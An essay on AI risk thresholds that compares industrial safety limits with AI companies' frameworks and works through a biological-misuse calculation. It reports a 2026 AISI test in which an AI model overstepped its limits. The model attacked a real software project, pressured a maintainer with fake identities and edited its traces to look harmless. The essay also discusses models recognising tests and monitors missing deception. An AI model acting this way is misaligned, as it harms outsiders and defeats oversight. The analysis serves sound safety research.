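Critics also object that people have no reason to tolerate terrorism because, unlike bathtubs, it has no benefit. Mueller and Stewart answer that once a risk falls to about 1 in a million a year, people tend to do little about it whether or not it brings a benefit, as with lightning. That is a fair defence of calling the risk in the United States "acceptable". It doesn't apply to Northern Ireland, where the risk was in the tolerable band, because HSE's definition of "tolerable" requires a benefit in return.

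### Where a death rate is enough

The method works well for traffic accidents. They kill tens of thousands of Americans every year, so there is a long record. Even a terrible crash kills few people compared with the yearly total, so no single crash can change the average much. The causes, such as speeding, drunk driving and bad roads, change slowly, so last year's deaths are a good guide to next year's.

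Northern Ireland had a long record of terrorism, and the severity of attacks was limited in practice. The deadliest, the Omagh bombing of 1998, killed 29 people. But the causes of the violence were unstable, and an average taken in 1969 would have been far too low by 1972. In the United States, most recorded terrorism deaths occurred on a single day, September 11, 2001, and the worst attack so far can't be used to estimate how deadly the worst possible attack would be.

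When a danger lacks one of these features, a regulator can still start from the death rate, but must also explain how a much worse event could happen and what would hinder it. Mueller and Stewart do this for nuclear terrorism, and their conclusion depends on how hard it is to obtain a bomb and move it undetected.

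## AI hazards that do not come from rival states

Mueller and Stewart doubted that terrorists could build a nuclear bomb, partly because they would need a workshop staffed by top scientists and technicians. An AI model that gives expert advice could do some of these specialists' work, which would weaken one of the reasons for that doubt. Terrorists would still have to get past the guards around the nuclear material.

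A terrorist who takes advice from an AI system still fits the traditional definition of a threat, which requires both intent and capability. Part of the capability, though, comes from a company that means no harm. Other AI hazards fit the definition less well. An accident involves no intent, and a system that oversteps its operators' limits may be pursuing the task they gave it.

### Capability and intent, by source of harm

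| Source of harm | Who or what has the capability | Who intends harm | Whom a limit can bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by individuals or groups | The user, with the model's help | The user | The developer and anyone else who controls access |
| Accident | The system | Nobody | Whoever builds, tests or runs the system |
| System acting against its operators' intentions | The system | Possibly nobody | Whoever builds, tests or runs the system, including before release |
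| Gradual harm from many systems together | No single system | Nobody | All operators jointly, through a regulator or legislature |

Suppose a man wants to poison a reservoir but doesn't know how. Criminal law already forbids the poisoning, and a risk threshold for AI won't change what he wants, so the threshold can only limit the help he gets. It therefore has to bind the developer, who decides which questions the model answers and who may use it. The developer can't see the man's intentions, and a toxicology student may ask the same questions. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download gives up most control over later users, so the limit has to apply before publication.

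Accidents are the closest of these hazards to what safety regulators already deal with. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the American company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic later counted four after a further review, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. A limit on such accidents has to apply to both the partner, whose test contained the mistake, and Anthropic, whose models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

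The connection was an accident, but what a model does with a connection also depends on its alignment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines alignment in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has. Poor alignment doesn't require malice. A courier who drives along the pavement to deliver a parcel on time means no harm but still endangers pedestrians.

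Gradual harm is the hardest to attribute. If every newspaper in a country slowly handed its reporting over to similar AI models, no single paper would do noticeable damage, but after twenty years few people would be left who could check what the models write. A limit on each model would not prevent this, because every publisher could show that its own model met the limit. Limits on individual systems can also miss the combined risk of sudden disasters. If a thousand companies each run a system with an independent 1 in 1 million chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 1 in 1,000. Someone has to be responsible for this combined risk, since no individual company is.

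### The July 2026 test

AISI tests whether criminals could use AI models for cyberattacks. In July 2026 it was challenging models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure the most the models could do. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems.

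In the most serious run, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, public software project whose developers had no part in the test. The model then used invented identities to press a maintainer, one of the people who approve changes to the project, to accept the code. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the model had first tried permitted methods and failed. An outside developer examined the submitted code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers, who did not accept it. The model was still pressing them when it reached the run's text limit.

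UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent (a model working through a task by itself) left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

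AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs its instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, which may have pushed the models towards forbidden ones. But some models went beyond their limits even with correct instructions. AISI also had not told the models not to deceive people online, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved. HSE's definition of a tolerable risk includes periodic review to catch this kind of change.

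A limit that applied only to public releases would not have covered the episode, because the operator was a government institute testing a configuration that no customer could buy. A limit meant to prevent such episodes has to apply to testers as well as developers.

### What the institute and Anthropic concluded

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the test would be mostly at fault. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined the question for AISI by replaying the situation without a real internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to make it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

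After sixteen such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers stopped and asked it, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people.

The model often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial environment, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. The researchers listed fifteen kinds of invalid reason, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They called this likely "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that favours whatever conclusion lets the task continue. They suspected that training had rewarded finished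 tasks too strongly, but they lacked the training records to check.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day in October. The company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. Similar information made little difference once the attack was under way. The model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggested that a kind of "momentum" was responsible.

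The two sets of replays are compatible, because AISI made its edits just before the model submitted the code, when the plan was already well advanced. Together they suggest that an operator should not rely on a model to reconsider partway through an attack. A warning worked much better before the attack began, and stopping the attack later would probably require a control outside the model.

Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That is reassuring about ordinary customers, but less so about tests in which people switch the safeguards off. Järviniemi and colleagues also point to another Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic itself concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour in that case because the model's written reasoning made it look justified.

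AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the July behaviour was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% or lower for the other four, which included Anthropic's newer models. However, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results it received as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it may behave differently on the real internet.

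Anthropic and AISI differ over why the newer Anthropic models did better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. AISI's position is stronger, because the newer models mentioned the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. If test recognition explains the difference, the low rates may not hold in ordinary work.

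After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty. Neither term is a probability, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the change was or whether it crossed a limit.

The traditional test of capability and intent gives a confusing result for Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the model acted to complete its task, and nothing suggests that it wanted to hurt the maintainer, so by that test it was not a threat. Yet it behaved in some ways like the intelligent adversary that ONR keeps out of its numerical framework. When people challenged the malicious code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. Past failure rates are therefore a weaker guide to a system that can respond to scrutiny with deception than to a mechanical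 part such as a valve, even if the system has no hostile intent.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is concerned mainly with states. It warns that one country might use superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to dominate all the others. Rivals would have strong reasons to stop such a project first. They could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from trying. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

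In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the intolerable event is a rival's bid for dominance, no matter how safely the rival runs its laboratories. The paper says it does not advocate attacks on other countries' AI facilities, but analyses a situation that may soon exist, as Cold War strategists analysed nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war. It contrasts this with proposals that a single state should seize a monopoly on superintelligence, or that somebody should disable the world's AI chips to prevent a loss of control. The distinction is fair, but deterrence still works only if governments believe that a rival would really carry out the attack.

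Governments must also be able to tell when someone has crossed the line. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a bid for AI dominance may look like ordinary business. The same data centre can train a model for drug research or one that designs more powerful models, and a better training method may be undetectable from outside the building. A government would have to choose between waiting for proof and acting on suspicion, as in preventive war.

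The proposed answer relies on intelligence agencies learning what rival projects are doing, and on states distinguishing destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI. On this view, states already have the means and the motive to threaten such projects, so the choice is whether to manage this situation well or badly. Spying is a reasonable answer for very large projects, which employ many people and use a great deal of electricity, but a less convincing one for a small team with an unusually good idea.

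*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could prevent a race by slowing both sides down. But if better security, normally a safety measure, made AI projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of ballistic attack, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

Deterrence cannot set a limit for accidents in a country's own laboratories, because threats only influence deliberate choices. In July 2026 the British institute AISI was testing an American company's model, and neither was seeking dominance. AISI learned of the problem only about three days after the first unauthorised actions. A foreign government would have had little chance of noticing sooner, and no strategic reason to intervene on behalf of one software project.

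If an accident could spread across borders, a rival state would have a reason to sabotage a reckless project, and fear of this might persuade a government to abandon it. That would reduce accidents, but it would not establish how safe the remaining work must be. A rival watching from abroad may be unable to distinguish an experiment with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster from one with a 1 in 1 million chance. Fear of sabotage could also make laboratories more secretive. AISI published its mistakes so that other testers could learn from them, which is harder to do if a hostile government might use the account to choose targets.

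### Humanity as the thing to protect

In *Existential Security* (2020), the political scientist Nathan Sears proposed that security policy should protect humanity rather than any one state. He was concerned with threats that people create and that could cause the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. He argued that policies designed to protect individuals or nations were poorly suited to such threats, and that thinking in terms of national security could make them worse. The security dilemma, for example, can worsen the threat from nuclear weapons.

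Sears's approach aims to protect humanity as a whole, so it covers accidents, which deterrence leaves out. A system that could kill people everywhere should face the same risk limit whether a rival or one's own laboratory built it. The approach does not set that limit, however, because deciding to protect humanity does not determine how small the chance of failure must be.

Hobson and Corry responded in 2023 that existential security might globalise power instead of safeguarding humanity. Their concern makes sense in light of securitisation theory, because someone has to declare the emergency. Unlike most nations, humanity has no government that can speak for it and that people might be able to replace. The states and institutions already strong enough to act worldwide would probably speak in its name, and people elsewhere would have little say over the emergency measures.

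If a powerful state bombed a foreign data centre and claimed to have saved humanity, the claim would be hard to disprove, because no catastrophe would have happened whether or not the bombing had prevented one. The difficulty of disproving such claims is a weaker objection to a published limit that binds every laboratory, including those of the states that enforce it, than to a general licence to act whenever someone judges that humanity is in danger.

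### Arms races and safety limits

Fear of a rival can also affect the limits a country sets for its own systems. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an AI arms race with China is weakening established safety thresholds in the United States. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and focus mainly on military uses such as intelligence and target selection.

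Khlaaf and Myers West's main historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found modern risk analysis. Starr supported the use of atomic bombs against Japan, so he was not indifferent to military needs. Yet for nuclear power he recommended an upper limit on risk of about 1 in 10,000 per person per year, the figure HSE later adopted for the public. They conclude that an arms race need not stop a country from setting strict limits. The example only partly supports this conclusion, because Starr's figure was for civilian power stations. The bomb project went ahead on far less settled ideas of what risk was acceptable.

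Starr also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks, and elected representatives and regulators should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West apply this standard when they object to AI companies choosing their own limits and then citing national security as a reason to move quickly. They add that autocratic and military organisations tend to put collective survival ahead of the individual, and they see the same shift in American AI policy. HSE limits both individual and societal risk, so counting collective harm is not autocratic in itself. The danger is dropping the individual limit once someone invokes the nation's survival.

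They also argue that lower standards could weaken the United States. AI models create new ways for hackers to get into military systems, and an unreliable model can cause mistakes in the field. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

Part of their case is out of date. In 2025 they treated harm from autonomous AI systems as speculative, but a year later Mythos 5 was using false identities against a real software developer. This doesn't weaken their main argument, since the case for firm limits on military use is stronger if models can do such things without being told to.

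The usual reply is that falling behind is also a risk. Khlaaf and Myers West write that supporters of rapid adoption want to preserve America's lead over China and believe that faster military use of AI would help democracies stay ahead. US Vice President JD Vance said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Khlaaf and Myers West regard the claimed military advantage as unproven, but a government still cannot ignore the possibility that a less careful rival will gain a decisive advantage.

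Suppose two countries each run an AI project with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe that would strike both. The combined annual risk is about 1 in 5,000. If one country relaxes its standards to move faster and its project becomes ten times as risky, the combined risk rises to about 1 in 900. If the second country does the same, the combined risk rises to about 1 in 500, and neither is ahead. If it keeps its standards instead, it falls behind and still faces more than half of that risk. Its fear of falling behind is therefore reasonable, but matching its rival nearly doubles the chance of catastrophe for its own citizens.

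Under HSE's rules, the advantage of keeping up could count as a benefit only while the risk stayed below the upper limit. In this example, both countries started at HSE's individual limit for the public and ended well above it.

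## Risk thresholds and the capability thresholds used in their place

The two countries in that example knew each project's yearly chance of catastrophe and had a limit to compare it with. Real AI developers have neither. Their published frameworks mostly limit what a model can do, on the assumption that a model without certain abilities can't cause certain harms. Whether such a limit keeps the risk low enough depends on how many people would misuse the ability, how often they would succeed, and how well the safeguards work.

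### The parts of a risk threshold

A risk threshold limits the probability of harm of at least a given severity within a given period:

P(harm of at least S within T) ≤ p

S is the severity, T is the period, and p is the highest probability that the company or regulator will accept. HSE's criterion for a major industrial site has this form, with S at 50 deaths, T at one year and p at 1 in 5,000. A limit line on an FN chart gives one such threshold for each number of deaths. If a company states S but not p, it has said which disaster it wants to avoid but not what probability of that disaster it would accept.

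The formula also needs a list of the events that count. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compared the thresholds used in other industries to see what an AI threshold would have to specify. One of its examples is the American rules for rocket launches, which used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total permitted risk hardly changed, because the three earlier limits added up to 90 in a million.

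A short period can also leave out some of the risk. Twelve months would suit a company's business calendar, but a group might need several years to develop a biological weapon, so an attack made possible by this year's model could fall outside the period. The threshold also has to specify whether p covers the total risk or only the risk that the model adds to the existing risk.

Copying the acceptable probability p from another industry doesn't settle what p should be for AI, because regulators disagree widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the frequency that regulators call acceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year.

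### Easier things to measure

| Type of threshold | What it measures | Use that Koessler and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The amount of calculation used to train the model | A first filter, to pick out models for closer scrutiny |
| Capability | What the model can do in tests | The main trigger for extra safeguards |
| Risk | The probability and severity of harm | A basis for setting capability thresholds, and one consideration among several in decisions |

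Developers can count computing operations exactly and forecast the total before training starts. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But the number of operations is a poor guide to harm. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, so the limit may miss a dangerous model and include a harmless one.

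A model's capabilities affect its risk but don't fully determine it. If a model can guide a novice through making a toxin, somebody might use it to do so. The risk also depends on things that a test of the model can't measure, such as how many people want to make the toxin and how well hospitals could respond. The same model is much less dangerous in a laboratory with fifty vetted users than on a website where anyone can download it.

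### Setting capability thresholds from a risk limit

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. They proposed that a company first state a risk threshold, then map the routes from a model's abilities to the harm, and then set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the risk threshold. The company would then test its models against the capability threshold, because it can measure abilities more reliably than risks.

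This approach puts different dangers on one scale. Without a common measure, a company might allow a hundred times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. The approach also makes the company decide how much risk is too much before it has a finished model to sell. xAI's framework shows why the timing matters. xAI published a draft with specific capability thresholds, and in July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final framework, published that August, left those thresholds out.

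Koessler and colleagues also urged caution, because there have been few AI accidents to learn from and nobody fully understands why models fail. The relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack. A strict limit would also reward companies for producing low estimates of risk. As a partial remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggested asking separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, so that no single assessor could manipulate the overall estimate.

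They concluded that risk thresholds should "inform, but not determine" decisions until risk estimates improve. For example, a company whose estimate exceeds the risk threshold might keep its capability threshold unchanged because it has good reason to distrust the estimate. Exceeding the risk threshold could still oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

### A worked example: biological misuse

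All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people. Its analysts assume that:

- ten groups a year seriously attempt such an attack, and all of them seek the model's help;
- each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model;
- safeguards, such as filters and user checks, stop nine groups in ten from getting any useful help.

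On average, one group a year gets help. To keep the added risk within the limit, that help may raise the group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 10,000, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. In general:

largest permitted increase in success rate = p ÷ (attempts per year × share of groups that get help)

The permitted uplift, meaning the factor by which the model multiplies an attacker's chance of success, is therefore 2.

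Developers can't measure this by watching real attacks, but they can ask novices to carry out a harmless stand-in for one step of an attack, some with the model and some with only the internet. Suppose that 20% of novices complete the hardest step without the model, and that the model helps with no other step. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so doubling the success rate at this step doubles the attacker's overall chance. The capability threshold is then a 40% completion rate with the model's help, above which the developer needs stronger safeguards.

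Without any safeguards, all ten groups would get help, and the threshold would fall to 22%. It would also fall if the model helped with a second step, since an improvement of about 41% at each of two steps doubles the overall chance. A developer that tested each step separately against a limit of 40% would miss the combined effect.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the uplift that the limit would then permit.

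| Assumption, with its original value | Cautious value | Permitted uplift | Hopeful value | Permitted uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (10) | 30 | 1.3 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Share of groups that get help (1 in 10) | 1 in 2 | 1.2 | 1 in 50 | 6 |
| Success rate without the model (1 in 10,000) | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 11 |

The threshold depends most on the success rate without the model, but only because that rate's plausible values span a factor of 100, compared with 10 for the number of attempts and 25 for the safeguards. The range is hard to narrow because so few attacks are on record. At the hopeful value, the risk would stay within the limit even if the model helped every novice complete the step. At the cautious value, the threshold is 22%, and a study would need roughly 6,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 22% from 20%.

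If all three assumptions take their cautious values, the permitted uplift is less than 1%, but if all three take their hopeful values, the model would be allowed to multiply an attacker's chances by about 168. A regulator that relied on this calculation alone would in effect be basing its decision on the choice of assumptions. The calculation is still useful for showing where better information would help most and how much a developer could gain by improving its safeguards, the only one of the three assumptions it controls.

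The example also leaves out people who attempt an attack only because they expect a model to help them. Even if the safeguards blocked all help, one extra attempt a year would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, which would use up the whole limit.

### Thresholds set without a risk limit

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, responded to this uncertainty by recommending "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. They proposed thresholds for eight types of risk.

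| Type of risk | When the risk becomes intolerable |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | The model is substantially more useful than existing sources for planning and carrying out an attack |
| Cyberattacks | The model can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, helps attackers change methods faster than defences develop, or exposes new kinds of target |
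| Autonomy | The model can copy itself or escape, carry out open-ended work that improves AI models, substantially speed up sensitive research, or help develop lethal autonomous weapons |
| Persuasion and manipulation | The model makes fraud more effective than current techniques, or its misinformation causes immediate severe harm |
| Deception | The model can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety |
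| Toxic content | The model produces illegal content on request, or its output has strong links to large-scale violence or human rights violations |
| Discrimination | The model's bias exceeds accepted industry standards and leads to substantially unequal outcomes |
| Economic disruption | Systems can displace so many workers, without adequate support, that large groups have no means to live |

None of these thresholds includes a probability. Raman and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that the thresholds should ideally come with a stated risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood. Some of the thresholds also describe harm that has already happened. A developer can test before release whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but not whether its output has already incited violence. Crossing that kind of threshold would be a reason to withdraw the model, but it would come too late to prevent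 the first disaster.

Their case study on CBRN weapons makes the first row more precise. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it raised an adversary's chance of success at any relevant stage of an attack by at least 25 percentage points, or if it raised the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan by 25 points on a scale of 0 to 100. They would also do so if the model brought novices halfway to expert performance, provided that this was a gain of at least 10 points.

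Raman and colleagues set these levels below what they considered severe to leave a margin of safety, which they thought especially important for models that anyone can download. They described the 25-point figure as roughly equivalent to a warning level Anthropic had used for its own tests. The figure did not come from a limit on deaths or attacks.

In the worked example, where 20% of novices complete the hardest step unaided, the 25-point rule would set the threshold at 45%, close to the calculated threshold of 40%. But if the step were harder and only 2% of novices could complete it unaided, the rule would allow the rate to rise almost to 27%. That would multiply an attacker's chances by almost 13.5 and add more than twelve times the permitted risk. A rule in percentage points is easy to apply because it requires no estimate of how many attackers exist, but it is most lenient for the steps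 that the fewest people can complete unaided.

Another of their case studies covers models that deceive their evaluators. Tests for deception were immature, so Raman and colleagues used a model's ability to tell a test from real use as a warning sign that is easier to measure. A model that guessed would be right half the time, so they set the limit at 60% accuracy, unless there was strong evidence that the model was aligned. They had little confidence in this number. A model hiding its ability could answer at random and score 50% however well it recognised tests.

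### What experts agreed on

The survey by Schuett and colleagues, carried out in September and October 2024 with the policy network OECD.AI, shows that specialists were far from agreeing on numbers. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The questions covered what thresholds should be like, how to justify them, who should set and check them, and what should happen when a model crosses one. Academia, government, business and civil society each accounted for 20% to 26% of the participants who gave their sector.

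| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| A company should examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Participants also rejected leaving thresholds to governments alone, though less firmly, with an average of −0.42. The statement that thresholds should be numerical had the highest share of neutral answers, at 32%. This is a little surprising, because participants strongly wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds, and words such as "severe" are hard to verify. Some may have thought that a description of an ability could be precise enough to verify without numbers.

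Participants outside the private sector tended to support the proposal to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds, with an average of 0.70, while those in the private sector were almost neutral, at −0.08. Private-sector participants were also less supportive of requiring a company to notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold. These differences fit the concern about conflicts of interest, but company staff may also know more about how unreliable the estimates are.

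The survey is limited because it did not ask directly whether thresholds are a good idea, so its questions may have encouraged participants to assume that they are. Another limitation is that Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 proposal. An open consultation with 45 participants gave critics more opportunity to object, and one argued that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Most participants who discussed compute thresholds wanted to combine them with other types of threshold.

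### What the companies call unacceptable

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fifth version in under five months. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind clauses in the table below come from the versions quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), and either company may have reworded its framework since.

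| Company and subject | Key words | What the clause contains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Severity, in words |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | Consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" | Severity, by comparison |
| Anthropic, sabotage by misaligned AI | "substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe" | Likelihood and severity, in words |
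| Anthropic, automated research | "double the rate of progress" | Neither |
| OpenAI, severe harm | "death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage in the hundreds of billions | Severity, as an approximate number |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | "heightened risk of severe harm" | Likelihood and severity, in words |
| Google DeepMind, misalignment | "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria" | Neither |

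None of these clauses gives a probability. OpenAI's is the most specific about harm, but a company could accept a 1 in 10 chance of thousands of deaths, or refuse a 1 in 10 million chance, without contradicting it. Google DeepMind set no risk limit for its misalignment levels because it considered them exploratory and illustrative.

The 3.4 policy does not define a level of risk that Anthropic will never accept. Instead, the company promises to publish regular Risk Reports explaining whether the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". In HSE's terms, the policy has no unacceptable region, so any risk could be tolerable if the benefits were large enough. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry. For known chemical and biological weapons, it says a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely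 to cause catastrophic harm". This is a risk threshold stated in words, with "significantly" in place of p. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it.

Anthropic's earlier wording came closer to setting a limit, though it was no more precise. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to act promptly to reduce interim risk "to acceptable levels" if it could not immediately put the required safeguards in place. The February 2026 version dropped a commitment to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers wrote that they had at first been particularly concerned about this change, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also noted that the company was not weakening any existing safeguards.

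Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much judgement a capability threshold can involve even when it contains a number. A model can cross it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. That means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. If models normally became 9 times more powerful in a year, by a measure that combines computing and efficiency, they would have to become 81 times more powerful in a year.

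On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company made the decision "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers expected progress as well as the abilities of existing models. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way an inspector can measure a radiation dose.

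Crossing this threshold doesn't automatically stop a release. The policy requires delay in some cases, for example if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. On 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the aim was for safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). That is a reason for caution at any level of risk, so it doesn't show how much risk the company will accept.

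### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published scores for the frameworks of twelve companies. Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the process. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. A score of 0% meant the framework did not mention the subject, and 100% meant an exemplary commitment.

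Anthropic came first overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median score was 18%. Scores were lower for "setting a risk tolerance", which means stating the most risk the company will accept. Meta had the highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Every other company scored below 10%, including Anthropic, whose May 2025 policy was reviewed.

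Stelling and colleagues broke this score down into several parts, which explain why it was so low:

- **A description of unacceptable harm.** Most companies had one. Meta earned 75% here for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI earned 50% for a figure of "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages", which covered misuse but not loss of control.
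- **A tolerance that combines severity with probability.** No company had one. OpenAI received 10% for putting numbers on severe harm, and Meta received 10% for hoping to encourage better ways to quantify risks and benefits.
- **A process for choosing the tolerance.** Almost every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input, and for justifying departures from the norms of other industries.

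These scores rate written commitments, so a company with careful private methods but a vague public document would score badly. The weights also reflect SaferAI's priorities, and SaferAI had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. Other rankings differ. AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. But the finding on probability doesn't depend on the weights, because anyone can check that none of the twelve documents contains one.

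The low scores partly reflect an ambitious standard. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54% overall and 39% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues took the 39% figure as a sign that the industry had not yet developed good methods for risk analysis.

### The companies' case against numbers

The companies' main defence is that they can't yet calculate the risk. In the 3.4 policy, Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It therefore asks developers to make a strong case for safety in whatever way suits the evidence. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually judge the arguments.

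The worked example supports part of this defence. If the permitted uplift can be anywhere between 1% and 168-fold, depending on which reasonable assumptions are used, a precise limit would give a false impression of knowledge. It could also do harm if it led a company to focus on the dangers that are easiest to count.

But the same uncertainty can support opposite policies. Raman and colleagues treated it as a reason to set thresholds early. Cohere, a smaller developer, excluded autonomous and self-replicating AI from its framework because it considered studies of the danger "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". If poor evidence justifies excluding a danger, a company has less reason to fund better studies of it.

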